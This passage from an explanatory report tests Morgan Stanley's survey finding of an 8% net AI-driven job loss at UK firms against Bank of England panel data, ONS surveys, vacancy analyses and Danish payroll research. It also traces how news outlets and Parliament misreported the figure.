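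None of this shows that British boards are hastier than others. UK executives reported about the same productivity gains as executives elsewhere, which is the opposite of what Hinds's argument implies, unless they were overestimating. Glean also has a commercial interest in persuading employers that AI works best alongside existing staff, since those staff would use its software.

### Job protection

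The survey results fit badly with the idea that weaker job protection explains the UK figure, and searches found no source that offers supporting evidence. British employers can generally dismiss people more easily than German or Japanese employers can, yet German and Japanese firms lost a slightly larger share of their jobs. American firms, which face the fewest legal limits on dismissal, lost a far smaller share than British firms.

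Employment law may affect how firms cut jobs more than how many they cut. A German company that cannot easily dismiss five clerks can wait for five to leave and not replace them, and the net job loss is the same.

Strict employment rules can also discourage hiring, because they make it harder to reverse a bad hire. The Learning and Work Institute's *Labour market briefing February 2026* (2026) lists new employment rights and higher hiring costs among the domestic reasons for concern about UK jobs. If the rules affected the UK's result at all, employers may have hired less because they expected stronger protections.

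### Evidence from vacancies

Alongside its story on the survey, Bloomberg analysed ONS data on online vacancies, which do not depend on executives' opinions about what AI has done. According to Insurance Journal, vacancies had fallen by 37% since 2022 in occupations likely to be affected by AI, such as software development and consulting, and by 26% in other occupations.

For every 100 vacancies they had in 2022, the exposed occupations had 63 left and the others had 74. If vacancies in the exposed occupations would otherwise have fallen at the same rate as in the others, something specific to the exposed occupations accounts for 11 of the 37 vacancies they lost. On this comparison, AI could therefore explain at most about 30% of their fall, and whatever reduced vacancies in other jobs would explain the rest.

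Other analyses of British adverts have found larger gaps.

| Analysis | Start | More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | 2022 | −37% | −26% |
| McKinsey | Spring 2022 | −38% | −21% |
| Egan | Mid-2022 | Almost −40% | Less than half as much |

Egan compares only the most and least exposed fifths of jobs, and leaving out the middle probably widens the gap. All three studies start near the 2022 peak in vacancies, so occupations that had been hiring unusually fast would show a steep fall even without AI.

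The figures also have limits as a measure of hiring. In response to a freedom of information request, the ONS (2026) said that its main vacancy survey collects only the total number of vacancies at each business. Figures by occupation come from online adverts, and one advert can cover several posts.

More importantly, a gap in lost vacancies between exposed and other British occupations cannot show why Britain did worse than other countries, because exposed occupations may have lost vacancies at a similar rate in Germany or Japan. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports an average fall of 6.1% across 39 countries in adverts for occupations with many tasks that AI could automate.

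#### Newer research on British vacancies

In *Canaries in the column?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Schlicht (2026) combined several measures of exposure to AI. Job adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. These appear to be average yearly changes between 2023 and early 2026. Over three years, yearly falls of 15% and 6% would compound to about 39% and 17%, close to Egan's results.

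Customer service and administrative jobs had some of the sharpest falls, as one would expect if AI were taking over routine correspondence and scheduling. The pattern disappeared when Schlicht compared industries instead of occupations, because a single industry can employ both accountants and building services staff. She thinks it is too early to attribute the decline to AI with confidence, because pandemic over-hiring, remote work and higher labour costs may also have contributed.

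Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, tried to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. They had nine AI models rate how much AI could help with the tasks in each occupation, then compared job adverts for more and less exposed occupations in the same local areas. After ChatGPT's release, an occupation ranked 30 percentile points higher for AI exposure had 8.4% fewer new adverts than they would otherwise have expected.

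But exposed occupations had been declining relative to others since the late 2010s, and most could also be done from home. Once the researchers adjusted for remote work, the negative effect disappeared. Exposure was then associated with more adverts using ratings from seven of the nine models and slightly fewer using the other two, and the combined result was indistinguishable from zero. This agrees with what Lambert and Schindler found for junior hiring. However, exposure and remote work overlap so heavily that it is hard to be sure the adjustment separated their effects correctly.

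The timing also counts against the AI explanation. Bloomberg's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reports that vacancies in exposed roles were falling before ChatGPT appeared, fell further just afterwards, and have risen since summer 2024. If so, they were rising during the year for which British executives reported an 8% net job loss from AI. This is compatible with Bloomberg's earlier 37% figure, because vacancies could have recovered slightly and still been far below their 2022 level.

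Individual occupations can look much worse. Two days before that analysis, Bloomberg's *AI-Led Job Losses Bite for London’s Coders, Lawyers and Analysts* (2026) reported that a recruitment website listed about 80 finance analyst jobs in London, down from more than 350 four years earlier, though this covers only one job title on one website.

Jobs that AI can barely do have also declined. Fortune (2026) reported in August that job adverts in British manufacturing were 58% lower than in June 2022, a steeper fall than in any of the exposed groups in the table. Serôdio found in *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* that by the year to March 2026, employment in the least exposed occupations was 2% to 4% below its 2021 level, while employment in highly exposed occupations had grown since ChatGPT's release. He blames planning restrictions, energy prices and taxes for much of the decline in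 physical work.

The most recent figures suggest that costs matter more than AI. Vacancies fell to 690,000 in August to October 2026, the lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic, and the decline was concentrated in smaller businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). The Irish Times' *UK unemployment falls to lowest in a year but vacancies slide* (2026) had named labour costs as a factor a month earlier. In Morgan Stanley's first survey, the smallest firms were the ones that reported a net job gain from AI.

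### Data that would separate the explanations

Morgan Stanley may already have data that would help explain the UK figure. Separate British results for listed and unlisted companies would test the effect of shareholder pressure, and results for low-paying and high-paying employers would test the effect of costs. The bank could also publish the reasons British executives gave for using AI, for comparison with those it has published for the United States.

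Properly separating the effect of employment costs from that of AI would require data on headcount, AI use and the increase in employment costs for the same firms. The Decision Maker Panel has covered all three. With enough firms, researchers could sort them into four groups by AI use and cost increase, then compare how employment changed. The figures below are invented.

| Change in jobs | Small cost increase | Large cost increase |
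|---|---|---|
| Firms without AI | 0% | −3% |
| Firms with AI | −2% | −9% |

In this example, higher costs alone remove 3% of jobs and AI alone removes 2%. If the two effects were independent, firms with both would lose about 5%, but they lose 9%. The extra 4 points would suggest that higher costs had pushed firms to replace people with AI.

The firms in each group would need to be similar in size and industry, because firms that use AI tend to be larger. Researchers would also have to record how many staff work from home. The University of Warwick's summary of Lambert and Schindler's study includes a similar call for detailed data on workplace AI use, to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

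Following the firms for longer would help test the remaining explanations. As with the car companies, if firms refilled the posts once sales recovered, that would suggest the economy had caused the cuts. If British firms refilled them while sales stayed flat, because the software had not done what they expected, Hinds would have a stronger case. Comparing these records with those of German firms, which did not face the British tax rise, would show whether any of these explanations accounts for the gap between the two countries.

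## What other surveys find about AI and UK jobs

Morgan Stanley's first survey found a net job loss of 8% from AI at UK firms in one year. Other surveys of British employers found effects close to zero. The most detailed of them, by Yotzov and colleagues, found an average net loss of 0.14% over three years.

The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Either the surveys reached different kinds of firms, different people answered them, or differences in the questions led to different answers.

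### How the larger survey worked

Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 4,100 of the nearly 6,000 firms were in the other three countries, leaving roughly 1,900 in the UK. Morgan Stanley probably interviewed about a tenth as many UK firms.

The British firms belong to the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel. Its organisers choose firms at random from those with ten or more employees, and the median firm has about 100. About 64% of respondents are finance directors, 14% are chief executives and 15% are other senior managers.

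In the survey, executives chose one of five answers to describe how adopting AI had affected the number of employees over the past three years. The researchers gave each answer a value so they could calculate an average.

| Answer | Value in the average |
|---|---|
| Increase of more than 5% | +7.5% |
| Increase of less than 5% | +2.5% |
| No effect | 0% |
| Decrease of less than 5% | −2.5% |
| Decrease of more than 5% | −7.5% |

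For the UK, the researchers weighted the answers by employment, so large firms count for more. "No effect" made up 89% of the weighted answers. The other 11% included both increases and decreases, which largely cancelled out and averaged about −1.3%. The overall figure is therefore −0.14% (−1.3 × 0.11).

If that figure applied to all payrolled employees in the UK, it would amount to about 42,000 jobs over three years, compared with 2.4 million for an 8% loss.

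The survey's five answer options limit what it can measure. A firm that lost 30% of its jobs counts as −7.5%, so the average could not have reached −8% even if every firm had chosen the lowest answer. But this limit is not the main reason the result is so small. Even if all of the 11% of firms had cut jobs, they would have needed to lose 73% of their jobs on average for the overall loss to be 8%.

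The researchers also compared the panel with official data and found that, over the past decade, employment growth at the panel's firms has risen and fallen with growth in national payrolls. Before the comparison, they adjusted the panel's data to have the same average and spread as the official series, so the match shows that the panel gets the timing of changes right, but not necessarily their size.

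### The UK is last in both surveys

British firms reported the largest losses of the four countries, both for the past three years and for the next three.

| Country | No effect so far | Past three years | Expected, next three years | Morgan Stanley, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 89% | −0.14% | −1.36% | −8% |
| US | 89% | −0.09% | −1.19% | +2% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | −0.06% | −4% |
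| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | +0.05% | −2% |

The larger survey partly supports Morgan Stanley's ranking. In both surveys, British firms did worse than German and Australian ones. But American firms did best of these four countries in Morgan Stanley's first survey and second worst in the larger one.

The British and American results from Yotzov and colleagues are too close to tell apart statistically. If 9% of firms in each country had reported a small effect and 2% a large one, the margin of error on the gap of 0.05 percentage points would be about 0.1 points. Weighting by employment would probably widen that margin. The gap of 0.21 points between the UK and Germany is less likely to be due to chance.

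Britain's last place therefore doesn't seem to be unique to AlphaWise's sample. But coming last by a fraction of a percentage point is very different from losing 8% of jobs, and the larger survey doesn't support the contrast between British cuts and American growth.

### What firms expect

British executives expected AI to reduce their workforces by about 1.4% over the next three years, ten times the effect they reported for the past three. When the panel answered the same question between February and April 2025, the expected reduction was 0.8%.

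The researchers asked some of the British firms that expected a reduction how it would happen. These firms expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more employees leaving. Morgan Stanley similarly found that many of the lost jobs in its survey were posts that firms left empty.

Employers have overestimated such effects before. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to its 2025 global survey expected AI to reduce their headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting a reduction over the next year has since risen to 39%.

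Executives on the British panel have also tended to predict the direction of changes in their firms' total employment correctly, but not the size. When one firm expected to grow 10 percentage points faster than another over the following year, it actually grew about 4.7 points faster on average. The 1.4% could be too high for the same reason. It could also be too low, because the executives gave it before the AI systems released later in 2026 existed.

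A revised version of the study still finds almost no net change in jobs across the countries surveyed. Orrell (2026) reports in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* that 78% of firms now use AI, up from 69% in the earlier version, and that more than 40% expect it to increase or reduce their employment.

### Official figures on British firms

The ONS asks about AI in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, a voluntary survey of UK businesses. In June 2026, 63% of the firms that used AI to improve their operations said it had not changed their headcount, 6% reported a decrease and 1% reported an increase. Medium-sized firms were the most likely to report a decrease, at just under 7%.

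The ONS figure for job cuts in December 2025 was 4% of firms using AI. The rise to about 6% in June suggests that cuts were becoming more common, but some of the increase may be because the June figure covers only firms using AI to improve operations, which were more likely to cut jobs than other AI users.

The British Chambers of Commerce found even less change at small and medium-sized firms, where 95% of those using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce.

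The ONS results count firms, not jobs. A firm that loses one employee and a firm that loses 500 both count as one decrease, so the results can show that job cuts are uncommon but not how large they are.

The published percentages for the three answers add up to only 70%. The remaining 30% of firms apparently said that they were not sure or that the question did not apply. If the unsure firms had lost more jobs than the others, the published percentages would understate AI's effect. Large firms were especially likely to be unsure how widely their staff used AI.

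The response rate was 26.7%. The survey leaves out finance and insurance, but so did Morgan Stanley's first survey.

### Productivity shows a similar gap

The surveys' findings on productivity differ almost as much as their findings on jobs. British executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had raised their firms' sales per employee by 0.29% over three years, while Morgan Stanley's British respondents reported a productivity gain of about 11.5% in one year.

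The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, includes a more recent estimate from the Decision Maker Panel. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firms now put the gain at about 0.5% over three years. The Bank calculates that this added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth from early 2024, an effect it calls "modest".

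Morgan Stanley's survey found an 8% net job loss from AI at UK firms. Both this loss and the productivity gains its respondents reported are roughly 30 to 40 times the corresponding figures for AI users on the Bank's panel. Blaming AI for cuts with other causes would inflate the job losses but not necessarily the productivity gains. The survey may have reached firms where AI had changed much more, or people who saw larger effects of every kind.

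The comparison isn't exact, because Morgan Stanley's respondents may have been thinking of time saved on particular tasks instead of sales per employee.

### Can both results be right?

Morgan Stanley surveyed only firms that use AI, while Yotzov and colleagues also included firms that don't. This explains very little of the difference between their results. Even if the 71% of British firms that used AI accounted for the whole effect Yotzov and colleagues found, their average job loss would be 0.14% ÷ 0.71, or about 0.2%, compared with Morgan Stanley's 8%.

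If a smaller group of firms accounts for all of the loss, the loss within that group must be larger. The ONS finds that only 35% of firms with ten or more employees use AI, partly because it measures use differently. Of those, 10% say they use it extensively, which is 3.5% of all firms that size. In the table, jobs at firms outside the group are assumed not to have changed.

| Firms responsible for the whole effect | Share of all firms | Their average loss over three years |
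|---|---|---|
| All firms | 100% | 0.14% |
| AI users, according to Yotzov and colleagues | 71% | 0.2% |
| AI users, according to the ONS | 35% | 0.4% |
| Extensive users, according to the ONS | 3.5% | 4% |

These estimates are rough because the ONS shares count firms, while the 0.14% gives more weight to large employers. Even so, Morgan Stanley's firms would have to be very unusual. If one group of firms lost 8% of its jobs to AI and the rest lost none, that group could employ only about 1.75% of the panel's workers (0.14 ÷ 8). The group could be larger if other firms had added jobs because of AI.

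The ONS figures lead to the same problem. If 7% of AI-using firms cut jobs and the rest made no change, the firms that cut would have to lose an average of 114% of their jobs for the overall loss to be 8%, which is impossible. If all the firms that were unsure or said the question did not apply had also cut jobs, about 36% of firms would have made cuts, and those cuts would have needed to average 22%. That is possible, but there is no evidence that most of those firms cut anything.

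The sampling error in Morgan Stanley's survey, about 3 points under the assumptions used earlier, is much too small to close the gap.

### One year or three

The different time periods make the results harder to reconcile. The three years that Yotzov and colleagues studied include all of the year covered by Morgan Stanley's survey. A firm that lost 8% of its jobs to AI in that year should report at least as large a loss over the three years, unless AI had added jobs earlier.

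Memory could affect the answers, since an executive may remember the staff who left last spring but forget those who left in 2023. Even so, an executive whose firm had just lost 8% of its jobs to AI would be unlikely to answer that AI had made no difference.

Other surveys that ask about a single year find job cuts at more firms. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents reported cuts, about twice the ONS figure for medium-sized British firms. S&P Global found that the share of businesses worldwide that had reduced their workforce because of AI over 12 months was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had increased it. But two-thirds of McKinsey's respondents reported little or no change. For the average loss in its survey to reach Morgan Stanley's 8%, the 14% would have had to cut more than half of their jobs on average, assuming no change elsewhere.

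### Industry and company size

Morgan Stanley chose industries where it expected large effects, but the larger survey does not show heavier losses in those industries. The table compares the larger survey's British results with Morgan Stanley's results for Europe, which combine the UK and Germany.

| Industry in the larger survey | UK, past three years | UK, expected over next three | Morgan Stanley, Europe, past year |
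|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and storage | −0.4% | −1.2% | −3% |
| Manufacturing (Morgan Stanley: cars) | −0.1% | −1.3% | −13% |
| Wholesale and retail | −0.1% | −2.0% | −6% to −7% |
| Health | 0.0% | −0.7% | −6% to −7% |
| Real estate | +0.1% | −1.2% | −6% to −7% |

The simple average of the five past results is −0.1%, almost the same as for the whole British panel. Transport had the largest loss in the British data but the smallest in Morgan Stanley's European data.

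The categories do not match exactly. Carmakers are a small part of manufacturing, so heavy job losses among them could have little effect on the average for the whole industry. This is less of a problem for real estate or transport, where the categories are closer and the gap is still several percentage points.

Company size probably explains little either. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger British firms expected AI to remove more jobs, but a firm ten times the size of another expected a loss only about half a percentage point greater over three years. In Morgan Stanley's survey, the best and worst size groups were 19 points apart in a single year.

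The Decision Maker Panel also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. The smallest firms in Morgan Stanley's survey reported a net gain in jobs, so including more of them should have brought the survey's average loss closer to zero.

### How extensively firms use AI

Differences in how deeply firms use AI are a more promising explanation. A company where two people use a chatbot to write emails and a company that has automated its customer service can both say they use AI. The ONS found that the average firm using AI had adopted only 1.6 of the technologies the ONS asks about, up from 1.4 in late 2023. Only 15% of firms using AI said more than half of their employees used it in their daily work.

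Morgan Stanley's survey could show a much larger effect than a survey of ordinary firms if most of the firms in its sample used AI extensively. But the survey only required firms to have used AI for at least a year, so light users would have qualified too.

Extensive AI use alone would not explain Morgan Stanley's figure of an 8% net job loss in one year. The calculation above attributed every lost job to firms that use AI extensively, and even then they lost only about 4% of their jobs over three years.

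### What the questions asked

Morgan Stanley calculated the net change from three separate figures, while Yotzov and colleagues asked executives for it directly. The two methods should give the same result if executives answer consistently, but people often don't.

Suppose a retailer with 200 staff automates some of its accounts work. It does not replace six people who leave, and it hires four people for its website. If asked separately how many jobs were lost and added because of AI, the finance director might count all six losses but none of the website hires. The survey would then record a net loss of 3%. If asked only whether AI had changed the number of employees, the same person might think of the 198 people now on the payroll and answer "no effect".

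In the ONS results, around 10% of businesses said they were automating or replacing roles with AI, more than the share that reported a lower headcount because of AI. Some businesses probably replaced roles without employing fewer people overall, although the two questions may not cover exactly the same firms.

A list of possible effects can also prompt people to look for them. An executive asked how many jobs AI eliminated may feel that zero is an unhelpful answer, especially in a survey about AI. The Decision Maker Panel mostly covers sales, prices and wages, and its question about AI includes "no effect" as one of five simple choices, which could make small changes too easy to overlook. It is unclear whether Morgan Stanley's respondents could answer zero as easily.

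This explanation could account for a difference of several percentage points at firms with many staff changes. It does little to explain the productivity gap, because neither survey asked executives to add up separate productivity gains and losses.

### Who answered

Nearly two-thirds of the respondents on the British panel are finance directors, while Morgan Stanley probably looked for executives who knew their firm's AI strategy. Finance directors know how many people their firm employs and what they cost, but they may know less about why a department did not ask to replace someone who left.

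Only 3% of the finance directors on the panel used AI for more than five hours a week, compared with 15% of the chief executives. The finance directors may underestimate AI's effects because they use it less.

Yotzov and colleagues found some evidence that the answers depend on who is asked. They asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions they asked executives. The employees thought AI had raised employment at their firms by 0.33% over three years, while American executives thought it had reduced employment by 0.09%. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same firms.

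American executives and employees disagreed by less than half a percentage point. Differences between respondents would have to be far larger than that to explain most of an eight-point gap. Large numbers of false respondents could produce such a gap, but there is no direct evidence of them in Morgan Stanley's survey.

### Evidence from Danish payrolls

Employment records avoid the problem of asking executives what AI caused. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined an official Danish survey of firms' technology with monthly records of every wage payment. They compared employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with that firm's earlier trend, then checked whether these firms fell further below their trends than firms that had not adopted AI.

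Firms that adopted AI hired fewer people but did not lay off more. The shortfall was 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. It was 25% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% in others. Wages did not change.

These results suggest how executives could miss a large effect. A firm with 90 employees when it started using AI might have been on course to have 100 by late 2025. If AI adoption left it 11% short, it would have 89. An executive could easily report no effect, because the firm would have lost only one employee and the other ten jobs would never have been created, so nobody had to be dismissed from them.

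Morgan Stanley's method would miss many of those ten jobs too, because it counts existing jobs that disappear. The Danish study therefore makes large effects at early adopters more believable but does not confirm the bank's figure. An 11% shortfall over two to three years is also only about 4% to 5% a year.

The two studies have conflicting results on company size. The whole Danish effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whereas in Morgan Stanley's survey, firms with fewer than about 50 employees reported a net gain in jobs.

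Effects of this size are compatible with almost no change in national employment. The AI adopters that shrank relative to their earlier trends employed too few people to affect total employment in Denmark. Industries exposed to AI were losing jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

The study may overstate AI's effect, because a firm may start using AI when its managers already expect slower growth, and its hiring would then have weakened anyway. Yotzov and colleagues cite an earlier study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which estimated that chatbots had near-zero effects on Danish workers and workplaces as of 2024. The effect may have taken longer to appear, since the shortfall that Bonin and colleagues measured was still growing in 2025.

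### Which figure is nearer the truth?

For British firms that use AI, taken as a whole, the near-zero estimates are much more credible than Morgan Stanley's 8% net loss. The Decision Maker Panel selects firms at random, confirms who its respondents are and publishes its questions. It also covers about ten times as many British firms as Morgan Stanley's first survey probably did. The ONS and the British Chambers of Commerce used different samples and also found that few firms had changed their headcount.

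Those surveys' estimates could still be somewhat too low. Their questions are better at detecting jobs that firms cut than jobs they never created, and British firms seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring less. The Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025) reports that in the six weeks to late November 2025, more firms were telling the Bank's regional agents that they were not replacing people who left and were looking for efficiency gains instead. The summary does not specify how much of this was because of AI, but it suggests that Morgan Stanley's respondents were describing a real change in hiring, even if they attributed too much of it to AI.

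Morgan Stanley's figure is more plausible for a small group of firms that adopted AI early and use it heavily. The Danish results show that employment at such firms can be well below its expected level within a few years. But a net loss of 8% in one year would be high even for them, and the bank's sample may have included other firms.

The Bank could test how much the wording matters by asking half of its panel for the net effect and the other half for eliminated jobs, unfilled jobs and new hires. If the second group reported a loss of several percent, the questions would explain much of the gap between the two surveys. If it also reported a loss close to zero, the gap would have to come from Morgan Stanley's choice of firms or respondents.

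## How the finding was reported and received

Bloomberg's story of 26 January 2026 said the 8% figure came from the companies themselves and explained which companies Morgan Stanley had surveyed. Other outlets repeated the figure within hours, many without some of that information. A few reported it as a figure for the whole country, though it covered only selected firms.

### How the claim changed

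Eastern Eye's *UK workers face highest AI job losses among major economies* has a subheading with the claim that British firms "cut 8 per cent of workforce" because of AI. The text below it is more precise and includes both the one-year rule and the five industries. The word "cut" suggests dismissals, but about half of the job losses across the five countries were posts that firms left empty.

ITPro also mentioned the one-year rule and the industries, but wrote that AI "had caused" the losses, when the survey recorded only that executives thought so. Morning Star's *AI is taking more jobs than it is creating, research finds* said that companies had reported the figure, but left out the one-year rule. It also described about 8% of positions as disappearing, but that was the net loss, as British firms lost 23% of their jobs and added 15%.

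The Independent's *AI job cuts hitting UK hardest, research finds* left out the most. It opens by claiming that the UK is losing more jobs to AI than other large economies, which is true only of net losses. Japanese and German firms lost a slightly larger share of their jobs than British firms did, but hired more people.

The table shows which of Bloomberg's qualifications each article kept.

| Article | At least a year of AI use | Five industries | Firms' own reports of job losses |
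|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Journal (Bloomberg) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eastern Eye | Yes | Yes | In the text, not the subheading |
| ITPro | Yes | Yes | No |
| Morning Star | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | No | No | No |

The biggest change to the finding appeared on the same day as Bloomberg's story, when *AI drives 8% net job loss in UK, highest among major economies* (2026), from the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, reported "a net loss of 8% of jobs in the United Kingdom". That would be about 2.4 million jobs. *AI cuts more jobs in the UK than it creates* (2026), from the British Christian charity CARE, made a similar claim about the UK. It did name the five industries, but described the firms as having used AI "in the past year", which would include a company that had started a month earlier.

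Other mistakes concerned the comparison between countries. HRreview contrasted British job losses with the results in the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia, although only American firms reported a gain. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried a story titled *AI-driven job losses in Britain accelerating, Morgan Stanley says* (2026), but one survey covering one year can't show that losses are accelerating. The word may have come from Bloomberg's opening line, which said that the UK was losing jobs faster than other countries, not faster than before.

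The strongest label came in May, in Pound Sterling Live's coverage of the second survey. The article's web address contains the phrase "AI job loss capital", possibly from an earlier headline, but its text calls the UK one of the most exposed labour markets. The text is closer to the evidence, since at least one other country probably had a larger net loss in that survey. The article also reports that Morgan Stanley repeatedly described the change as "workforce reshaping" rather than mass unemployment.

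Journalists had little information to check the figure against in January, because Morgan Stanley did not publish it until 11 February, more than two weeks after the headlines.

### Earlier warnings and later responses

Several articles printed the finding next to earlier warnings from public figures. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had said in a speech earlier in January that AI could "usher in a new era of mass unemployment". The Independent and Morning Star quoted the speech and correctly dated it to earlier that month, but a reader skimming either article could mistake it for a reaction to the survey. Khan also presented mass unemployment as avoidable, saying the country could choose to use AI for "positive transformation and creation".

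The survey is weak support for Khan's argument. According to the Morning Star, he was worried about London because so many people there work in finance, law, accounting, consulting and marketing. Morgan Stanley's first survey covered none of those industries. The second, which included banks and professional services, would have been more relevant, but it came four months after the speech.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had also spoken before the study appeared. According to Insurance Journal, he warned in December 2025 that the UK should prepare for AI to displace workers. He also compared AI with computers and the internet as a technology that could raise growth across the economy. Oxford Economics had already published its sceptical report in early January, whereas Rebecca Hinds of Glean was responding to Morgan Stanley's findings.

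Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, spoke to the Morning Star for its article on the study. She warned that without regulation and union involvement, AI could become a tool "to drive down wages, intensify work, and concentrate wealth at the top". She wanted more investment in training, stronger rights at work, consultation before employers introduce AI, and a share of the productivity gains for staff.

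Her published comments don't discuss whether the 8% figure is accurate, and her case doesn't depend on it, because staff could reasonably ask for a say in how their employer uses AI even if it removed no jobs. The survey is more relevant to her demand for a share of the gains, because British firms reported that AI had made them 11.5% more productive. But Morgan Stanley published nothing on what happened to wages at those firms.

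### The government's response

On 27 January, the day after Bloomberg's story, an MP asked the government what the research meant for its policies and whether it would re-evaluate its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the research as showing that "the UK has experienced 8% net job losses from AI", which is a claim about the whole country.

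Kanishka Narayan, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied on 6 February that the government "notes the Morgan Stanley research". He said AI would affect the labour market, but that how and how much were very uncertain. He said the best way to protect jobs was for British businesses to stay competitive by adopting AI faster. He did not correct the wording of the question or say that the plan would change.

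Narayan also pointed out that jobs in the AI sector had risen by 33% between 2023 and 2024, to 86,000. That increase of about 21,000 jobs is less than 1% of the 2.4 million that the MP's wording implied. The two figures also measure different things, because the AI sector consists of companies that develop or sell AI, while Morgan Stanley asked carmakers, shops and other businesses that use AI about their own staff.

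The survey does not seem to have changed the government's position. On 12 January, two weeks before the story, Narayan had given much the same answer to a question about AI and unemployment. According to Parallel Parliament, he said the future scale of AI's effect was uncertain, and that the government was monitoring the data and planning for a range of outcomes.

#### The new unit

Two days after the story, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said in a speech on AI at Bloomberg's London headquarters, "Some jobs will go. Others will be created in their place" (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*). She announced a Future of Work Unit to study how AI affects jobs and coordinate help for workers. She also raised the government's target for training people in AI skills from 7.5 million to 10 million by 2030.

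The evidence links the announcement to the 8% figure only by timing, although the date and venue could suggest a reply. Kendall did not mention Morgan Stanley. According to the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, the announcement involved more than a dozen new partner organisations and an expert panel of academics, employers and trade unionists, which would have been hard to arrange in two days. The idea was also at least a year old, as the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation, says it recommended such a unit in January 2025.

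The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), a review of the evidence published the same day, does not cite Morgan Stanley in its footnotes. It reports that hiring had fallen faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but says the studies do not establish that AI was the cause, partly because exposed industries may also be more sensitive to interest rates.

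The assessment lists several gaps in the evidence, including the rate at which new jobs offset those that AI displaces. Morgan Stanley tried to measure this with its net figure, but only for selected firms and from executives' own estimates.

The UK's greater exposure to AI does little to explain its poor result in the survey. About 70% of British workers are in occupations that AI could affect, compared with 60% in the United States, according to International Monetary Fund estimates cited in the assessment. Most of that difference comes from jobs where AI is more likely to help people than replace them. The share of workers in jobs that AI is more likely to take over is 32% in the UK and 30% in the United States, a difference far too small to account for the ten-point gap between British and American firms.

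### The figure in the House of Lords

The 8% figure came up in Parliament again on 25 February, when Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, cited "estimates of net employment losses of around 8%", according to Parallel Parliament. He told the House of Lords that the government had apparently not tested a scenario in which AI displaces people much faster than it creates jobs, and asked whether ministers should stress-test their assumptions.

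Lord Pitkeathley was almost certainly referring to Morgan Stanley's survey, but did not name the bank, the firms it surveyed or the period. Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not question the figure. He said Lord Pitkeathley was right to raise the concern, and pointed to a new unit and a training target.

The request was more reasonable than the use of the figure. A stress test estimates what would happen in bad conditions, such as whether a bank could survive a one-third fall in house prices. Morgan Stanley's analysts had called their result a likely worst case. A government could sensibly model an 8% loss in several industries without believing that it had already happened across the country.

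Ministers discussed AI and jobs in other debates without using the 8% figure. On 4 February Kendall told MPs that AI would displace some jobs but was creating others, including 15,000 in the government's AI growth zones, according to Westminster Brief. The government had chosen these areas for new data centres and related investment. By 13 April the Chancellor had announced an AI Economics Institute to study the technology's wider economic effects. The government told the Lords that it was still unclear whether AI was responsible for the fall in hiring, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

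### The debate later in 2026

Unions and think tanks kept calling for more protection for workers, mostly citing evidence other than Morgan Stanley's survey. In May the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, called for new workers' rights based on its own survey, in which one in five workers said AI was making their job worse (IPPR, 2026). Surveys of workers can reveal problems such as closer surveillance and heavier workloads, which Morgan Stanley's job counts would miss.

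In June the government announced £20 million to help young people into work and an Early Careers Alliance to map how entry-level jobs were changing. The TUC called the measures "tentative first steps", according to Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say*. A month later the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan proposed a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, according to Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI*.

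Such a levy would have the same problem as the survey, because someone would have to decide which jobs AI had replaced. A company that had to pay for every job it attributed to AI would have a strong reason to blame weak sales instead. It could also leave posts empty without dismissing anyone, as many firms in the survey did. Better statistics would help only partly, and they do not exist yet. In July, a witness told the Commons Business and Trade Committee that the country lacked the data to follow AI's effects on work in real time, according to UK Parliament.

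By October, Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, had found that 52% of British finance chiefs expected AI to reduce their headcount, according to *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Straits Times. The story does not mention Morgan Stanley's 8% figure. It presents AI and high employment costs as reasons firms were growing without hiring, and as a political problem for the Labour government, now under Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Narayan, by then AI minister, had promised two days earlier to "never leave working people to bear the cost" of the technology.

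The headline repeated one of January's mistakes. Deloitte had surveyed 66 finance chiefs, more than half of them at companies in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, the indexes of the largest firms on the London stock market. The 52% is about 34 people, and would have a margin of error of about 12 points even if Deloitte had chosen the 66 at random. It doesn't describe "more than half of British firms", most of which are tiny, or measure how many jobs the companies would cut.

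### What the bank's economists said

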